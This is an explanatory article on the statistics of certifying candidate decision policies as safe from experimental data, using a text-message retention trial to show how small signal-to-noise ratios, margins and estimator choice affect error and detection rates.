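# Certifying many candidate policies as safe when their effects are small relative to the noise

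## What it means to certify a policy from experimental data

Safe policy improvement is the statistical problem of using data to replace a decision rule already in use with a better one, without worsening outcomes an organisation has committed to protect. The rule may set a patient's insulin dose, choose which users see an advertisement, or fix the settings a language model runs with. An organisation that runs experiments can usually write down far more candidate rules than it could try out, and because its data are noisy, some harmful candidates look harmless. To certify a rule is to declare it safe using a procedure that approves an unsafe rule no more often than a stated rate, such as one time in ten. This is hard when there are thousands of candidates and many have effects that differ from the tolerable limit by less than the measurement noise.

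### The text-message experiment

*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of this kind from a large consumer technology company. The company wants to retain more users by sending text messages, which it pays to deliver. It ran a randomised trial that assigned each user to one of two treatments with equal probability, and recorded retention and delivery cost.

A policy here is a fixed rule that assigns each user a treatment based on what the company knows about them. The baseline policy gives every user the same treatment and stays in force if no other policy is certified. The 2,949 candidate policies are all threshold rules, which roughly means that users whose score clears a cutoff get one treatment and everyone else gets the other. The scores are based on estimates of how users respond, and building the candidates used most of the trial's 1.2 million observations. Because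 a rule tends to look good on the data used to build it, the safety test needs separate observations, and the test set has only about 13,000.

The policy value is the average an outcome would take if the company applied the policy to its whole population. Each candidate has two, one for retention and one for cost. For outcome $j$ and policy $\pi$,

$$V_j(\pi) = E_X\Big[\sum_k \pi(k,X)\,\mu_j(k,X)\Big],$$

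where $X$ is what the company knows about a user, $\pi(k,X)$ is the probability that the policy gives such a user treatment $k$ (zero or one for a plain threshold rule), and $\mu_j(k,X)$ is the average outcome among such users under that treatment. Nobody has observed these values, since the trial handed out treatments at random and never ran a candidate. The data still allow an estimate. About half the users happened to get the treatment that a given candidate would have picked for them; counting each of these users twice and the others not at all yields an estimate that is right on average. The same 13,000 observations can therefore serve every candidate on the list.

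Retention is the goal outcome, the one the company wants to raise. A guardrail is an outcome that must not get worse than a stated limit. The margin is the amount of worsening the organisation tolerates, which it fixes before looking at the results. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) gives an example from Spotify. A change aims to increase the minutes of music people play, and podcast minutes serve as a guardrail so that music does not grow at the expense of podcasts. In the text-message case, retention is also one of the company's two guardrails. The gap in the table is the distance between a policy's value and the limit, and is positive when the policy is safe.

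| Outcome | Role | Margin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Goal and guardrail | None | $V_{ret}(\pi) - V_{ret}(\pi_0)$ |
| Delivery cost | Guardrail | Up to 50% above the baseline | $1.5\,V_{cost}(\pi_0) - V_{cost}(\pi)$ |

Retention is deliberately both the goal and a guardrail. As the goal, it ranks the candidates that pass. As a guardrail, it has no margin, so the certificate also covers the claim that retention has not fallen. The drawback is that a candidate that gives nearly everyone the same treatment as the baseline has almost the full 50% of slack on cost but almost none on retention.

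The company knows only an estimate of each gap. The standard error measures how far such an estimate would typically stray from the truth if one repeated the experiment many times. To allow for it, the analyst subtracts some number of standard errors, the critical value, from the estimate. The result is a lower confidence bound, a figure that lies below the true gap with a stated probability, and the policy passes if the bound is above zero. For one policy and one outcome, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, use the bound

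$$\hat L = \hat G - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\cdot SE,$$

where $\hat G$ is the estimated gap, $\alpha$ the error rate and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. At an error rate of 10% the critical value is 1.28. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate seems to raise retention by 0.6 percentage points with a standard error of 0.4. The bound is 0.6 − 1.28 × 0.4, or about 0.09, and the candidate passes on retention. Had the estimate been 0.4 points, the bound would have come to −0.11, and the candidate would have failed even though the best guess was still that it helps.

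This puts the burden of proof on the candidate. The test starts from the hypothesis that the policy has reached or crossed the limit, and if the data are too noisy, they fail to reject it. Companies also run tests that start from the opposite hypothesis. Schultzberg and colleagues describe how Spotify also runs a deterioration test on each success and guardrail metric, which assumes no harm and raises an alarm only on significant evidence of a decline. When the data are too noisy to reveal a decline, the alarm is about as rare for harmful changes as for harmless ones, so the absence of an alarm does not certify that a change is safe.

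### The guarantee

In words, the guarantee is that the probability of returning a policy that breaks any guardrail is at most $\alpha$. Cho and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 in the text-message case and write the condition as

$$P\big(\exists\, j \in S:\; V_j(\hat\pi) - (1+w_j)\,V_j(\pi_0) < 0\big) \le \alpha.$$

Here $S$ is the set of guardrails, $\hat\pi$ is the policy that the procedure returns, $\pi_0$ is the baseline, and $w_j$ is the margin, zero or negative, as a proportion of the baseline's value. The formula assumes that more of an outcome is better; for delivery cost, the test uses an upper bound instead. The condition has a strict version, which must hold at every sample size, and a weaker, asymptotic version, which must hold only in the limit as the sample grows. The asymptotic version therefore gives no formal guarantee at 13,000 observations. Cho and colleagues offer both because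 methods that hold at every sample size tend to be too conservative in practice.

A candidate's true values are fixed but unknown, so it either breaks a guardrail or does not. Chance enters through the data, since another draw of 13,000 users would have given other estimates and perhaps another choice. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, conclude that the constraint should apply to the algorithm rather than to each solution. They show that if each solution only has to look safe with confidence $1-\delta$, the chance of ending up with an unsafe one can be as large as $\delta$ times the number of solutions, capped at one. With 2,949 candidates at 10% each, the product exceeds one, so the bound does not rule out a 100% chance of ending up with an unsafe policy. A certificate at 10% therefore describes how the procedure behaves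 over repeated experiments, and does not mean that this particular policy has a 90% chance of being safe.

The word "any" in the guarantee also matters when a procedure chooses from a list of policies. When a company tests a single change that it picked in advance, and every guardrail has to pass, Schultzberg and colleagues prove that it can test each guardrail at the full level $\alpha$ without correction. A harmful change passes only if the test gives the wrong result on the guardrail that the change breaks. A procedure that chooses from a list lacks this protection, since it may return a policy that loses users on one draw of the data and a policy that overspends on another. If each of these has a 10% chance, one or the other can happen up to 20% of the time. The 2017 formulation by Thomas and colleagues gives every constraint its own error rate, so the error rates can add up in this way,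 although a user can combine two constraints into one. The formula in *SNPL* counts every breach against a single $\alpha$.

The question in this form goes back to *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, in which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) sought a learning algorithm whose probability of returning a policy below a user-chosen performance limit stays under a user-chosen cap. They tested it on simulated control problems and on advertising data from a large company. The algorithm held back part of the data for a single safety test and returned "No Solution Found" when no policy passed. Their safety condition covered one outcome. The 2017 paper allowed several constraints at once, and *Multi-Objective SPIBB* required a new policy to do at least as well as the baseline on each of several objectives. *CSPI-MT* kept to one outcome but tested many candidates together, partly because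 Cho and colleagues found that overly strict tests of a single candidate left the user with the baseline too often. *SNPL* combines the two extensions by testing many candidates against several guardrails.

These guarantees cover only what the experiment measured. A policy's value is an average over the population, so a policy can keep average retention steady while driving away some group of users. The guarantees also depend on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Thomas and colleagues warn in the 2015 paper that their guarantees become approximate when an application violates this assumption, and they mention that advertisers often retrain their policies daily for this reason.

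### Two ways to fail

A procedure makes a false certification when it certifies a policy that breaks at least one guardrail. It misses an improvement when it returns the baseline even though the list held a policy that was safe and better. The guarantee limits only false certifications. In the text-message case, a false certification means that the company loses users or overspends while believing it has evidence that it doesn't. A missed improvement means that the company loses the users a better policy would have kept, and this loss is hard to notice because nothing changes.

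Both the 2017 framework and *SNPL* can offer their guarantee only because they can fall back on the baseline, which is the company's existing policy. If no candidate passes, the company keeps that policy. Its retention gap is exactly zero and its cost is well inside the limit, so returning it never counts as a breach, however little data there is. This works only if keeping the existing policy is an option, and Thomas and colleagues concede that their framework may not be viable where some new decision has to be made. It also makes safety relative to the existing policy. If that policy is bad, a certificate guarantees only that the new one is not worse by more than the margin.

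Because the fallback is always allowed, a procedure can satisfy the formula for every $\alpha$ by ignoring the data and keeping the baseline, but it will never improve anything. The 2017 paper acknowledges this about an algorithm that always answers "No Solution Found", and leaves it to the designer to value such an algorithm poorly. An error rate therefore means little without the detection rate, which is the share of repeated trials in which the procedure returns a policy other than the baseline. Thomas and colleagues plot both for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets the insulin dose before meals and the guardrail is the prevalence of dangerously low blood sugar. Over 200 trials, a standard learning algorithm changed the treatment every time and often made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised such episodes. Their own algorithm never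 made low blood sugar more common in any trial, and it was already finding improvements with three to six months of data.

In the text-message case, Cho and colleagues compare procedures over 300 simulated runs, each drawn with replacement from the test set. They report the detection rate, the error rate and the expected improvement, which is the average gain in retention from the policy a procedure returns. To decide which policies are truly safe, they treat estimates from the entire dataset as the truth. This is hard to avoid with real data, but it means the reported error rates are measured against estimates that may themselves be wrong.

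Their error rate also differs from the quantity in the guarantee. It is the share of unsafe policies among the runs that returned a new policy (the paper's text has "satisfies our constraints", evidently for "violates"), whereas the guarantee limits the share among all runs. These shares can differ widely. Suppose that in 1,000 repetitions of an experiment, a procedure keeps the baseline 900 times and adopts a new policy 100 times, 60 of them unsafe. False certifications make up 6% of all runs, so the guarantee at 10% holds, but a company that has just adopted a new policy using this procedure has a 60% chance of having adopted an unsafe one.

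The same arithmetic shows that a procedure can achieve a low detection rate without using any data. A company could throw away its test set, roll a ten-sided die, and adopt a random candidate whenever a one comes up. This procedure would satisfy the formula at $\alpha = 0.1$ even if every candidate were unsafe, because it adopts a policy only 10% of the time. Its detection rate would also be 10%. In the text-message case, some candidates have an estimated gap of only about 0.008 standard errors, and a valid test of a policy that close to the limit does hardly better than the die.

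## The signal-to-noise ratio of a single policy

The signal-to-noise ratio measures how far a policy appears to be from a limit, in units of measurement noise. It is the estimated gap divided by the standard error of that estimate:

$$\hat r = \frac{\hat G}{SE}.$$

The lower confidence bound is above zero exactly when $\hat r$ exceeds the critical value, so at an error rate of 10% a policy passes if its ratio is above 1.28. In the invented retention example, the estimated gain of 0.6 points gives a ratio of 1.5, and the estimated gain of 0.4 points gives a ratio of 1.

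### The chance of passing

The ratio that an analyst computes is partly luck. van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, distinguish this observed ratio from the true effect divided by the standard error, and reserve the name signal-to-noise ratio for the latter. Here the true gap divided by the standard error is the true ratio, $r$. If the estimate is right on average and roughly normal, as averages over thousands of users usually are, the observed ratio equals the true ratio plus a draw $Z$ from the standard normal distribution. With critical value $c$, the chance of passing is therefore

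$$P(r + Z > c) = \Phi(r - c),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The table applies this formula at an error rate of 10% to one guardrail and one policy that the company picked in advance. It compares a safe policy with a policy that is over the limit by the same distance.

| Size of the true ratio | Chance of passing if safe | Chance of passing if unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 10.1% | 9.9% |
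| 0.5 | 22% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 39% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 76% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 96% | under 0.001% |

A policy exactly on the limit passes 10% of the time, which is the test's error rate. At a true ratio of 0.008, the safe policy would pass about 101 times in 1,000 experiments and the unsafe one about 99 times. For someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the probability that the policy is safe from 50% to only 50.7%. At a true ratio of 1, a safe policy is about 35 times as likely to pass as its unsafe counterpart, but it still fails more often than not. It needs a ratio of 1.28 to pass half the time and about 2.12 to pass 80% of the time. A policy with several guardrails has to pass on each of them, so its overall chance of passing is no higher than its chance on the guardrail it is least likely to pass.

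Low ratios are common even in medicine, where trials are expensive and researchers plan them carefully. Van Zwet and colleagues collected the main result of 23,747 randomised trials from the Cochrane database of medical reviews and estimated the distribution of the true ratios. Ignoring sign, the median ratio was 0.84, and a policy with that ratio would have a 33% chance of passing the test above. Most trials aim for an 80% or 90% chance of detecting an effect that doctors would care about, and van Zwet and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to treatments that do less than people hoped. Still, only a tenth of the trials had a ratio below 0.14, so 0.008 is very low by comparison.

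### How the ratio grows with the test set

The standard error of an average falls with the square root of the number of observations. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of what a single observation contributes to the estimated gap, then $SE = \sigma/\sqrt n$ and

$$r = \frac{G\sqrt n}{\sigma}.$$

The ratio grows with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data doubles it and a hundred times as much multiplies it by ten. The figures that Cho and colleagues give for the text-message data fit this rule. Their smallest ratio is about 0.002 with 1,000 observations and about 0.008 with 13,000. That is roughly a fourfold increase, close to the square root of 13, which is 3.6.

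Turning the formula round gives the sample size for an 80% chance of passing. A policy with true ratio $r_0$ at $n_0$ observations needs

$$n = n_0\left(\frac{2.12}{r_0}\right)^2.$$

For a true ratio of 0.008, the multiplier is about 70,000, so 13,000 observations would have to grow to about 900 million. Even if the company had used all 1.2 million observations in its trial for testing, the ratio would have risen only to 0.077 and the chance of passing to 11%.

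For policies a little further from the limit, the same formula gives manageable sample sizes. A true ratio of 1 requires 4.5 times the data, or about 59,000 observations, a twentieth of the trial. A true ratio of 0.5 requires 18 times the data, or about 234,000 observations. A company could plausibly get enough test data by using less of its data to build candidates and more to test them. A more precise estimator also raises the ratio, by lowering $\sigma$.

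### What the figure of 0.008 describes

A policy would need 900 million observations if its true ratio were 0.008. But the 0.008 that Cho and colleagues report is an observed ratio, which includes sampling noise. With 80% confidence, the true ratio lies between about −1.3 and 1.3, so the policy may be comfortably safe or may break the limit by more than a standard error. It fails on these data because 0.008 is far below 1.28.

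It is also the smallest of nearly 6,000 ratios, one for each of the 2,949 policies on each of the two guardrails. (The figure presumably ignores the sign, because a policy well over a limit has a large negative ratio.) A long list of threshold rules nearly always contains a policy this close to a limit. As the cutoff moves and more users get the costlier treatment, the delivery cost rises in small steps. If some candidates are under the limit of 50% above the baseline and others are over it, one of them will be very close to it. If the ratios on cost were spread evenly between −10 and 10, neighbouring candidates would be about 0.007 apart, and at least one would be within 0.0035 of the limit. Adding more candidates in between would lower the minimum without making any existing policy harder to certify.

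Whether the company can certify anything depends on the other end of the list. A policy is only as certifiable as its weakest guardrail, and the company needs just one policy that is strong enough on all of them. The relevant number is

$$r^* = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{j \in S}\, r_j(\pi),$$

which is the weakest ratio of the policy whose weakest ratio is largest. In the text-message case this number must have been well above the critical value. With 12,000 observations and the version of the guarantee that holds at every sample size, the procedure of Cho and colleagues returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs, even though the list also contained policies that would have needed hundreds of millions of observations.

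Their simulated data also indicate that the smallest ratio is a poor measure of how difficult a data set is. In their artificial example, which they describe as having a high signal-to-noise ratio, the smallest ratio was 0.137 at 1,000 observations, against 0.002 for the text-message data at the same size. With 2,500 candidates, their procedure found a new policy in only 20% of the simulated runs, while the best alternative procedure found one in 54%. On the text-message data at 1,000 observations, their procedure found one about 90% of the time, judging by the improvement they report over the next best. The two data sets differ in other ways too, including the margins, but if the smallest ratio determined how hard it is to certify a policy, the artificial example should have been much easier.

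### Errors of sign and exaggeration

A policy with a low true signal-to-noise ratio sometimes passes anyway, and its estimated effect may then have the wrong sign or be exaggerated. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) define an error of sign as a statistically significant result in the wrong direction, and the exaggeration ratio as the average factor by which significant results overstate the true effect.

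Gelman and Carlin's main example is a 2007 study of 2,972 people, which found that 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, against 48% for other parents. The difference of 8 percentage points had a standard error of 3.3 points. Other research on sex ratios at birth led Gelman and Carlin to expect a true difference well below one point. If it were 0.1 points, the true signal-to-noise ratio would be 0.03. A repeat of the study would then find a significant difference in the right direction 2.7% of the time and in the wrong direction 2.3% of the time, so 46% of significant results would have the wrong sign. Significant estimates would also exaggerate the size of the difference by a factor of 77 on average, because only differences of at least 6.5 points would be significant.

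Their test counts results in both directions. In a safety test only a favourable result leads to a pass, so the equivalent of an error of sign is a pass by an unsafe policy. How often this happens depends on the mix of policies that the company tests. For safe policies that pass, the average overstatement of the gap follows from the normal distribution:

$$1 + \frac{\varphi(c - r)}{r\,\Phi(r - c)},$$

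where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The next table assumes that the company tests equally many safe and unsafe policies, all at the same distance from the limit, and again uses an error rate of 10%.

| Size of the true ratio | Share of passes that are unsafe | Average overstatement of the gap for safe policies that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 49% | 220 times |
| 0.5 | 15% | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 3% | 2.0 times |
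| 2 | 0.1% | 1.2 times |

The 49% is compatible with an error rate of 10%, because the guarantee does not limit the share of passes that are unsafe. The overstatement arises because the policy needed favorable noise to pass. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020), van Zwet and Cator prove that the overstatement always grows as the chance of a significant result falls. They point out that corrections for multiple comparisons lower this chance. The larger critical values required for a long list of candidates therefore increase the overstatement for any policy that still passes.

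An exaggerated estimate can also lead someone to make the next experiment too small. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a drug that seems to reduce the rate of some event by 35% when the true reduction is 8%. The researcher calculates that a confirmatory trial needs 500 patients, which is far too few, and the trial fails. The same can happen with policies. A policy with a true ratio of 0.5 that passes has an observed ratio of about 1.85 on average. A company that planned a follow-up using this number would conclude that 1.3 times the original data gave it an 80% chance of confirming the result. The real chance would be 24%, and reaching 80% would take 18 times the original data.

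A company can correct for exaggeration if it knows how large such effects usually are. van Zwet and colleagues pull each estimate towards zero by an amount that depends on the distribution of signal-to-noise ratios across the Cochrane trials, and find that this removes most of the exaggeration. A company with records of many past experiments could do something similar. The method assumes the new experiment resembles the old ones, an assumption van Zwet and colleagues expect some statisticians to reject. It corrects only the estimate of how much a policy helps, so the company still needs a separate test to certify the policy is safe.

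There is some disagreement about how useful it is to calculate sign and exaggeration errors. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, quotes Gelman as saying that he thinks of these calculations as having "rhetorical value" for designing studies and interpreting results. This surprised Lakens, because Gelman and Carlin's 2014 paper recommends making them both before and after collecting data. The calculations are difficult to use in practice because they need a value for the true effect, which has to come from outside the experiment. Gelman and Carlin state that a calculation based on an effect estimated from the same data adds nothing. The same applies to the sample-size formula. Putting an observed ratio of 0.008 into it shows how the formula behaves near the limit, but reveals little about the policy that had that ratio.

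### Margins and tolerable harm

So far the limit has been fixed, but the organisation has some choice over where to put it. Statisticians call a test with a margin a non-inferiority test. For Spotify's guardrails, Schultzberg and colleagues choose the size of the experiment so that a change with no effect has a good chance of passing. This would be impossible with a strict limit, because a policy with no effect on the guardrail would be exactly on the limit and would pass 10% of the time, however much data the company collected.

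If $\Delta$ is the change in the outcome, with positive values meaning improvement, and $m$ is the margin, then the true ratio is

$$r = \frac{\Delta + m}{SE} = \frac{\Delta}{SE} + \frac{m}{SE}.$$

The margin adds $m/SE$ to every candidate's ratio. In the invented example, the candidate with an estimated gain of 0.4 points and a standard error of 0.4 had a ratio of 1 and failed. A margin of 0.2 points would have raised its ratio to 1.5, and it would have passed. (When the margin is a percentage of the baseline's value, as it is for delivery cost, changing it also changes the standard error somewhat, because the baseline's value is an estimate.) For a policy with no effect to pass 80% of the time, the margin has to be at least 2.12 standard errors, so as a rule of thumb, the standard error should be less than half the margin.

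A margin also reflects that some violations hardly matter. Suppose a policy has a true ratio of −0.008 on retention under a strict limit. If the standard error is 0.4 percentage points, the policy loses the company about 32 users in every million. Adopting it would count towards the error rate as a false certification, just as much as adopting a policy that loses 20,000 in every million. But the more harmful a policy is, the less likely it is to pass. The average harm from testing such a policy is the size of its violation multiplied by its chance of passing. For a single policy picked in advance, this product is never more than about 0.019 standard errors, which it reaches when the violation is about half a standard error. In the example, this is less than 0.01 percentage points of retention.

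It is therefore more informative to compare the standard error with the size of loss that the company would mind, say one percentage point of retention. If the standard error is 0.4 points, a policy that loses a full point passes a strict test less than once in 10,000 experiments, so the test is a good safeguard. If the standard error is 4 points, a policy that loses a point passes 6% of the time and one that gains a point passes 15% of the time, which makes the test nearly useless for the effects that the company cares about. The smallest ratio on the list could be 0.008 in either case.

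### Strict limits and repeated changes

The main argument for strict limits is that small permitted losses add up. Suppose the company in the text-message case adopted a policy that raised delivery costs by 50%, the most its margin allows, and then made that policy the baseline for its next search. A second policy could raise costs to 2.25 times the original level and a third to almost 3.4 times, with every step inside the margin. Ten successive tests of policies picked in advance would do at most about 0.19 standard errors of harm on average under a strict limit, while ten changes under a margin could do nearly ten margins of harm if the estimates were precise.

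A company can limit this drift and still use margins by measuring every new policy against the original baseline, so that all the changes share one margin. In large experiments, it also helps to test each guardrail for deterioration, as Spotify does. If a change worsens a guardrail by half the margin and the standard error is a tenth of the margin, the change will almost certainly pass the non-inferiority test, but the deterioration test will almost certainly detect the loss. The company then knows that it is accepting a loss. In a small experiment, the same loss would probably go unnoticed.

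Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, study a long chain of policy replacements. A learning procedure retrains a policy as data arrive, and the organisation decides in advance when the newest version will replace the one in use. Each deployed version becomes the benchmark for the next. They call an update unsafe if it lowers the policy value, and they limit the expected number of unsafe updates. They acknowledge that this does not limit the size of the losses.

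Zhou and colleagues compare simulated settings with low, medium and high signal-to-noise ratios of about 0.05, 0.11 and 0.28. Their ratio is the average improvement in policy value from one version to the next, over the first 25 steps, divided by how much that improvement varies between training runs. It therefore measures something different from the 0.008 of the text-message data. The noise in their ratio comes from training, so a larger test set would not reduce it. Waiting for more versions before updating does help, and follows the same square-root law. In their mathematical model, an update that skips ahead $h$ versions lowers the policy value with probability $\Phi(-r\sqrt h)$, where $r$ is their ratio, so halving the ratio means waiting about four times as long for the same level of risk.

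The settings differed mainly in how soon an update became safe enough. Each of the 400 simulated runs produced 60 versions. An organisation that adopted every new version would have made about 27.5 unsafe updates out of 59 in the low and medium settings and about 25 in the high one, so even at the high ratio a single step was unsafe more than 40% of the time. The settings diverged with longer waits. The smallest budget that allowed any update was 0.203 in the low setting, meaning that the least risky worthwhile update had a 20% chance of lowering the policy value. The smallest budget was 0.030 in the medium setting and zero in the high setting, because at least one possible update in the high setting did not lower the policy value in any of the 400 runs.

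The first update also came earlier in the high setting, about a fifth of the way through the period, compared with between 39% and 75% in the low setting, depending on the budget. With a budget of 0.01, the schedule in the high setting captured 82% of the gain from updating every time, compared with 53% for the best fixed interval. The same budget allowed no updates in the low setting. These risks are all estimated from the simulated runs, and Zhou and colleagues note that a formal guarantee would have to allow for the error in the estimates. They also applied the method to data from the International Stroke Trial, where the policy decides which patients get aspirin. There the smallest budget that allowed one update was 0.432.

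## What sets the standard error and how to reduce it

The standard error depends on the size of the test set, how the analyst estimates the value of a policy that nobody ran, and how many people that policy treats differently from the baseline.

### Estimating the value of a policy that nobody ran

Counting users twice if they happened to get the candidate's treatment works only when the experiment splits users evenly. Inverse-propensity weighting extends this idea to any known assignment probabilities. If $e(k,X)$ is the probability that the experiment gives treatment $k$ to a user with characteristics $X$, and user $i$ received treatment $A_i$ and had outcome $Y_i$, the estimate is

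$$\hat V^{IPW}(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(A_i,X_i)}{e(A_i,X_i)}\,Y_i.$$

A user who had a one-in-ten chance of getting the policy's treatment, and got it, counts ten times because they represent themselves and nine similar users who got something else.

The doubly robust estimator starts from a prediction $\hat\mu(k,X)$ of each user's outcome under each treatment, and uses the weighted data only to correct the prediction's errors:

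$$\hat V^{DR}(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_k \pi(k,X_i)\,\hat\mu(k,X_i) + \frac{\pi(A_i,X_i)}{e(A_i,X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat\mu(A_i,X_i)\big)\Big].$$

The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right in large samples if either the predictions or the assignment probabilities are right. In an experiment the probabilities are known, so poor predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. Cho and colleagues fit the predictions for each part of the data on the other parts, so no user's outcome influences the prediction for that user.

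The table below illustrates both estimators with invented data. The baseline gives everyone treatment A, the candidate gives B to users 1 and 2, and the experiment assigned A or B with equal probability. The last two columns show what each user adds to the estimated gap in retention before averaging.

| User | Candidate gives | Received | Stayed | Predicted chance of staying under A / B | Weighted | Doubly robust |
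|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | Yes | 0.6 / 0.7 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | B | A | No | 0.4 / 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | A | A | Yes | 0.8 / 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A | B | No | 0.3 / 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | A | A | No | 0.5 / 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

User 1 received B and stayed, which adds 1/0.5 = 2 to the candidate's weighted total and nothing to the baseline's. User 2 left and adds nothing to either, so the weighted estimate of the gap is 2/5 = 0.4. For user 1, the doubly robust estimator adds the weighted prediction error to the candidate's prediction, giving a score of 0.7 + 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 1.3. The baseline would have given A, which user 1 did not receive, so its score is the prediction of 0.6, and the difference is 0.7. For user 2, the candidate scores 0.5 and the baseline scores 0.4 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.4, a difference of 0.9. The doubly robust estimate of the gap is (0.7 + 0.9)/5 = 0.32.

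The standard error is the standard deviation of the column divided by the square root of five. It is 0.40 for the weighted estimate and 0.20 for the doubly robust one, but five users are too few for a reliable standard error. Users 3 to 5 add exactly zero under both methods, regardless of what they received or did, because the candidate and the baseline would have treated them the same way.

### Where the noise comes from

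For a policy that gives each user one definite treatment, let $e(X)$ be the probability of that treatment in the experiment, and let $\mu(X)$ and $s^2(X)$ be the mean and variance of the outcome under it. The variance of a single observation's contribution to the weighted estimate is then

$$E\Big[\frac{s^2(X)}{e(X)}\Big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mu(X)\big) + E\Big[\frac{1-e(X)}{e(X)}\,\mu^2(X)\Big].$$

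The term with $s^2$ reflects the unpredictability of what people do, and the middle term reflects differences between people. The last term comes only from chance in who received which treatment. Doubly robust estimation with accurate predictions removes it. Cho and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, no other standard estimator has a smaller variance in large samples.

The last term can be large when most outcomes are positive. If 90% of users stay whatever they receive, a user whom the candidate and the baseline treat differently contributes a variance of about 3.6 to the weighted estimate of the gap, but only 0.36 to the doubly robust one. Most of this reduction is possible without a good model. *Δ-OPE* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) subtracts a single constant from every outcome before weighting, and derives the constant that minimises the variance. In this example, subtracting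 0.9 would also reduce the variance to 0.36.

Low treatment probabilities inflate the variance that remains. If a user gets treatment B with probability $e$ and A otherwise, and both outcomes have variance $s^2$, then a user whom the two policies treat differently contributes

$$s^2\Big(\frac1e+\frac1{1-e}\Big)$$

to the variance of the gap. This is $4s^2$ for an even split, $11s^2$ if one treatment has a 10% probability, and $101s^2$ if it has a 1% probability. An experiment that gave one treatment to 1% of users would therefore need 25 times as much data as an evenly split one. If some kind of user could never get the treatment that a candidate prescribes, no amount of data would reveal the candidate's value. Cho and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every treatment has at least some minimum probability for every user. In the text-message trial that probability was one half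 throughout, so low propensities do not explain its small ratios.

### Why similar policies have tiny ratios

A user adds to the estimated gap in retention only if the candidate and the baseline would give that user different treatments. Similar policies are harder to compare because, as the policies differ on fewer users, the gap shrinks faster than the noise does.

Suppose that a candidate switches 2% of users to another treatment, and that this raises their chance of staying by 0.01, or one percentage point. Staying is a yes/no outcome with a standard deviation of 0.5, the experiment split users evenly, and the test set has 13,000 observations. The gap over the whole population is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or two users in every 10,000. Each switched user contributes a variance of 4 × 0.25 = 1 and everyone else contributes none, so the standard error is

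$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 1}{13{,}000}} \approx 0.0012.$$

The candidate's true effect is about 0.16 times its standard error. At an error rate of 10%, it passes 13% of the time, while a candidate with an equally large harmful effect would pass about 7% of the time. Giving the beneficial candidate an 80% chance of passing takes about 2.3 million observations.

The test set contains only about 260 switched users, and the ratio depends on their number alone. If $m$ is the number of switched users in the test set, $\tau$ the average effect on them and $s$ the standard deviation of the outcome, then

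$$r = \frac{\tau\sqrt m}{2s}.$$

So certifying the candidate is as hard as detecting a one-point effect in an experiment on 260 people. If a candidate switched everyone and had the same effect per person, its ratio would be 1.14.

An organisation drawing up candidates can raise the ratio by switching more users, as long as the effect on the added users is more than half the average effect on those already switched. A cautious candidate that switches only the few users with the largest expected benefit may therefore be harder to certify than a broader one, even though its benefit per switched user is larger.

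The cancellation is only partial when the margin is a percentage of the baseline's value. The limit on delivery cost is 1.5 times the baseline's cost, so a user whom both policies treat the same way still adds half of their baseline cost to the gap between the limit and the candidate's cost. These users add some noise, but they also widen the gap, which lets a harmless candidate pass.

Analysts lose much of this precision if they run a candidate against the baseline in an ordinary A/B test and compare the two groups' averages. In the example, the standard error would be 0.0088 instead of 0.0012, and an 80% chance of passing would take about 113 million users. An alternative estimator weights each outcome by the difference between the two policies' probabilities of choosing the action taken. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, proves that this estimator's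 variance is never larger than that of the comparison of averages, and is strictly smaller whenever the policies overlap and outcomes vary where they overlap. His empirical evidence comes from simulations, and he warns against reading the gains as predictions for real platforms. The method also needs each policy's probability of choosing each action, which can take a lot of computation for a language model because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens.

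In *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity*, Das, Lee and Sinha (2024) of Amazon use the example of a model that ranks the pictures on a product page. The new and old models often produce the same ranking, and only visits on which the rankings differ can show an effect. Finding all such visits means running both models on what may be billions of visits a day, so they check a random sample and estimate how often the rankings differ for each product. On a real experimentation platform, this lowered the standard error by 36%, equivalent to collecting about 2.5 times as much data. Sampling introduces some bias, but in their simulations it practically vanished once they checked up to 0.1% of the observations.

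This remedy cannot further reduce the standard error on retention for the text-message candidates, because the estimators that Cho and colleagues use already cancel out the users whom both policies treat alike.

### How small real effects are

Advertising experiments have to detect effects much smaller than one percentage point against a standard deviation of 0.5. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 field experiments with large American retailers and brokerages. The experiments cost $2.8 million in total, and most reached millions of customers. Even so, the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. Lewis and Rao conclude that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks.

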